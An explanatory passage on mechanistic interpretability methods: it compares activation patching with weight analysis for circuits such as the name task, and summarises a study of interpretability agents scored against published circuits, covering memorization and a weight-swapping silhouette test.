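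The limitation might be useful for monitoring. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest checking whether a hypothesis that explained a behaviour during training still explains it after deployment. If it doesn't, the model may be producing the same output for a different reason, which would be worth investigating even if nothing looks wrong.

### Where a computation happens and what it is

Patching shows where a computation happens but not what it is. For example, two heads might each lower the logit difference by 2 when their outputs are replaced with those from a prompt with the names exchanged. A heatmap would show the same value for both, even though one could be writing the answer, "Mary", and the other a signal that makes later heads attend to the first name.

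The weights can tell these heads apart, because only the first head's OV matrix writes the name "Mary" in a form that raises its logit. Patching can in turn show whether the model makes use of what the weights suggest:

| Claim | The weights count against it if | Patching counts against it if |
|---|---|---|
| A head copies names to the output | its OV matrix doesn't raise the logits of the names it attends to | output from a prompt with another name doesn't raise that name's logit |
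| One head directs another's attention | the later head's QK matrix barely reads what the earlier head writes | changing the signal to the later head's query has no effect |
| A direction carries a signal | later matrices ignore most of the direction | patching only the part they do read has no effect |

None of these failures is decisive. For example, an MLP could translate a signal that the weights of two heads seem unable to pass on, and redundancy could hide the effect of a patch.

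Agreement between patching and weight analysis is weaker evidence when the two methods share an assumption. Both usually treat the attention head as the unit of analysis, so both can miss a computation spread over several heads. Researchers also tend to use patching to choose which heads' weights to read. If patching misses a head because of redundancy, nobody reads that head's weights, so weight analysis can't reveal the omission. Reading the weights of all heads, or at least of a random sample, would make weight analysis a more independent check.

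People write the descriptions, and they often look at the same few prompts for both methods. If two properties always occur together in those prompts, both kinds of evidence can support the wrong description. In the name task, for example, the repeated name is always also the subject.

### Published circuits as an answer key

Researchers often judge new interpretability methods by whether they reproduce published circuits. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined the problems with this approach in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and some example prompts. The agent could view attention patterns, patch activations, project activations onto the vocabulary and write new prompts. It had to say what each component did, and GPT-5 compared its answers with the published descriptions.

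The agent seemed competitive with the human researchers, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and designed no experiments. Some disagreements between the agent and the published explanations used for scoring also suggested errors in those explanations. Earlier work had described head 2.6 of Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent found no consistent previous-token pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts from The Pile and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The published label might still be right for the name task, but scoring against it would have counted the agent's doubt as an error.

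An agent's explanation can also match the published one because of memorization rather than experiments. When asked about the name circuit without running any experiments, Claude listed the circuit's heads and their roles almost correctly, but added heads 1.4 and 2.2 to the duplicate-token class. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit. Most of the agent's explanations didn't use the published terms, so the memorization would have been easy to overlook.

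Haklay and colleagues mixed the agent's experimental results with scrambled ones to test whether it relied on memory. Its accuracy hardly changed at lower noise levels but fell substantially when more than 70% of the results were scrambled. Memory alone can't explain that fall. The stability below 70% could mean either that the agent remembered the answer or that it recovered the real pattern from noisy data.

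They also propose a test that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The researchers exchanged the QK weights and the OV weights separately, measured how far the predictions moved each time, and used the average as the distance between the heads. They then calculated a silhouette score for each grouping, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are closer to their own group than to any other:

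| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Coloured objects, GPT-2 Medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Tracking objects in boxes, Llama-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The published groups score much better than random ones, which suggests that they reflect something real. Their scores are still far from 1, and the groups for the coloured-objects task are barely distinct.

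A low score doesn't prove that a published grouping is wrong. Two heads can do the same job while reading from or writing to different directions in the residual stream, in which case exchanging their weights would break both. The test can also make dissimilar heads look similar, because self-repair can hide the effect of an exchange just as it can hide the effect of a patch.
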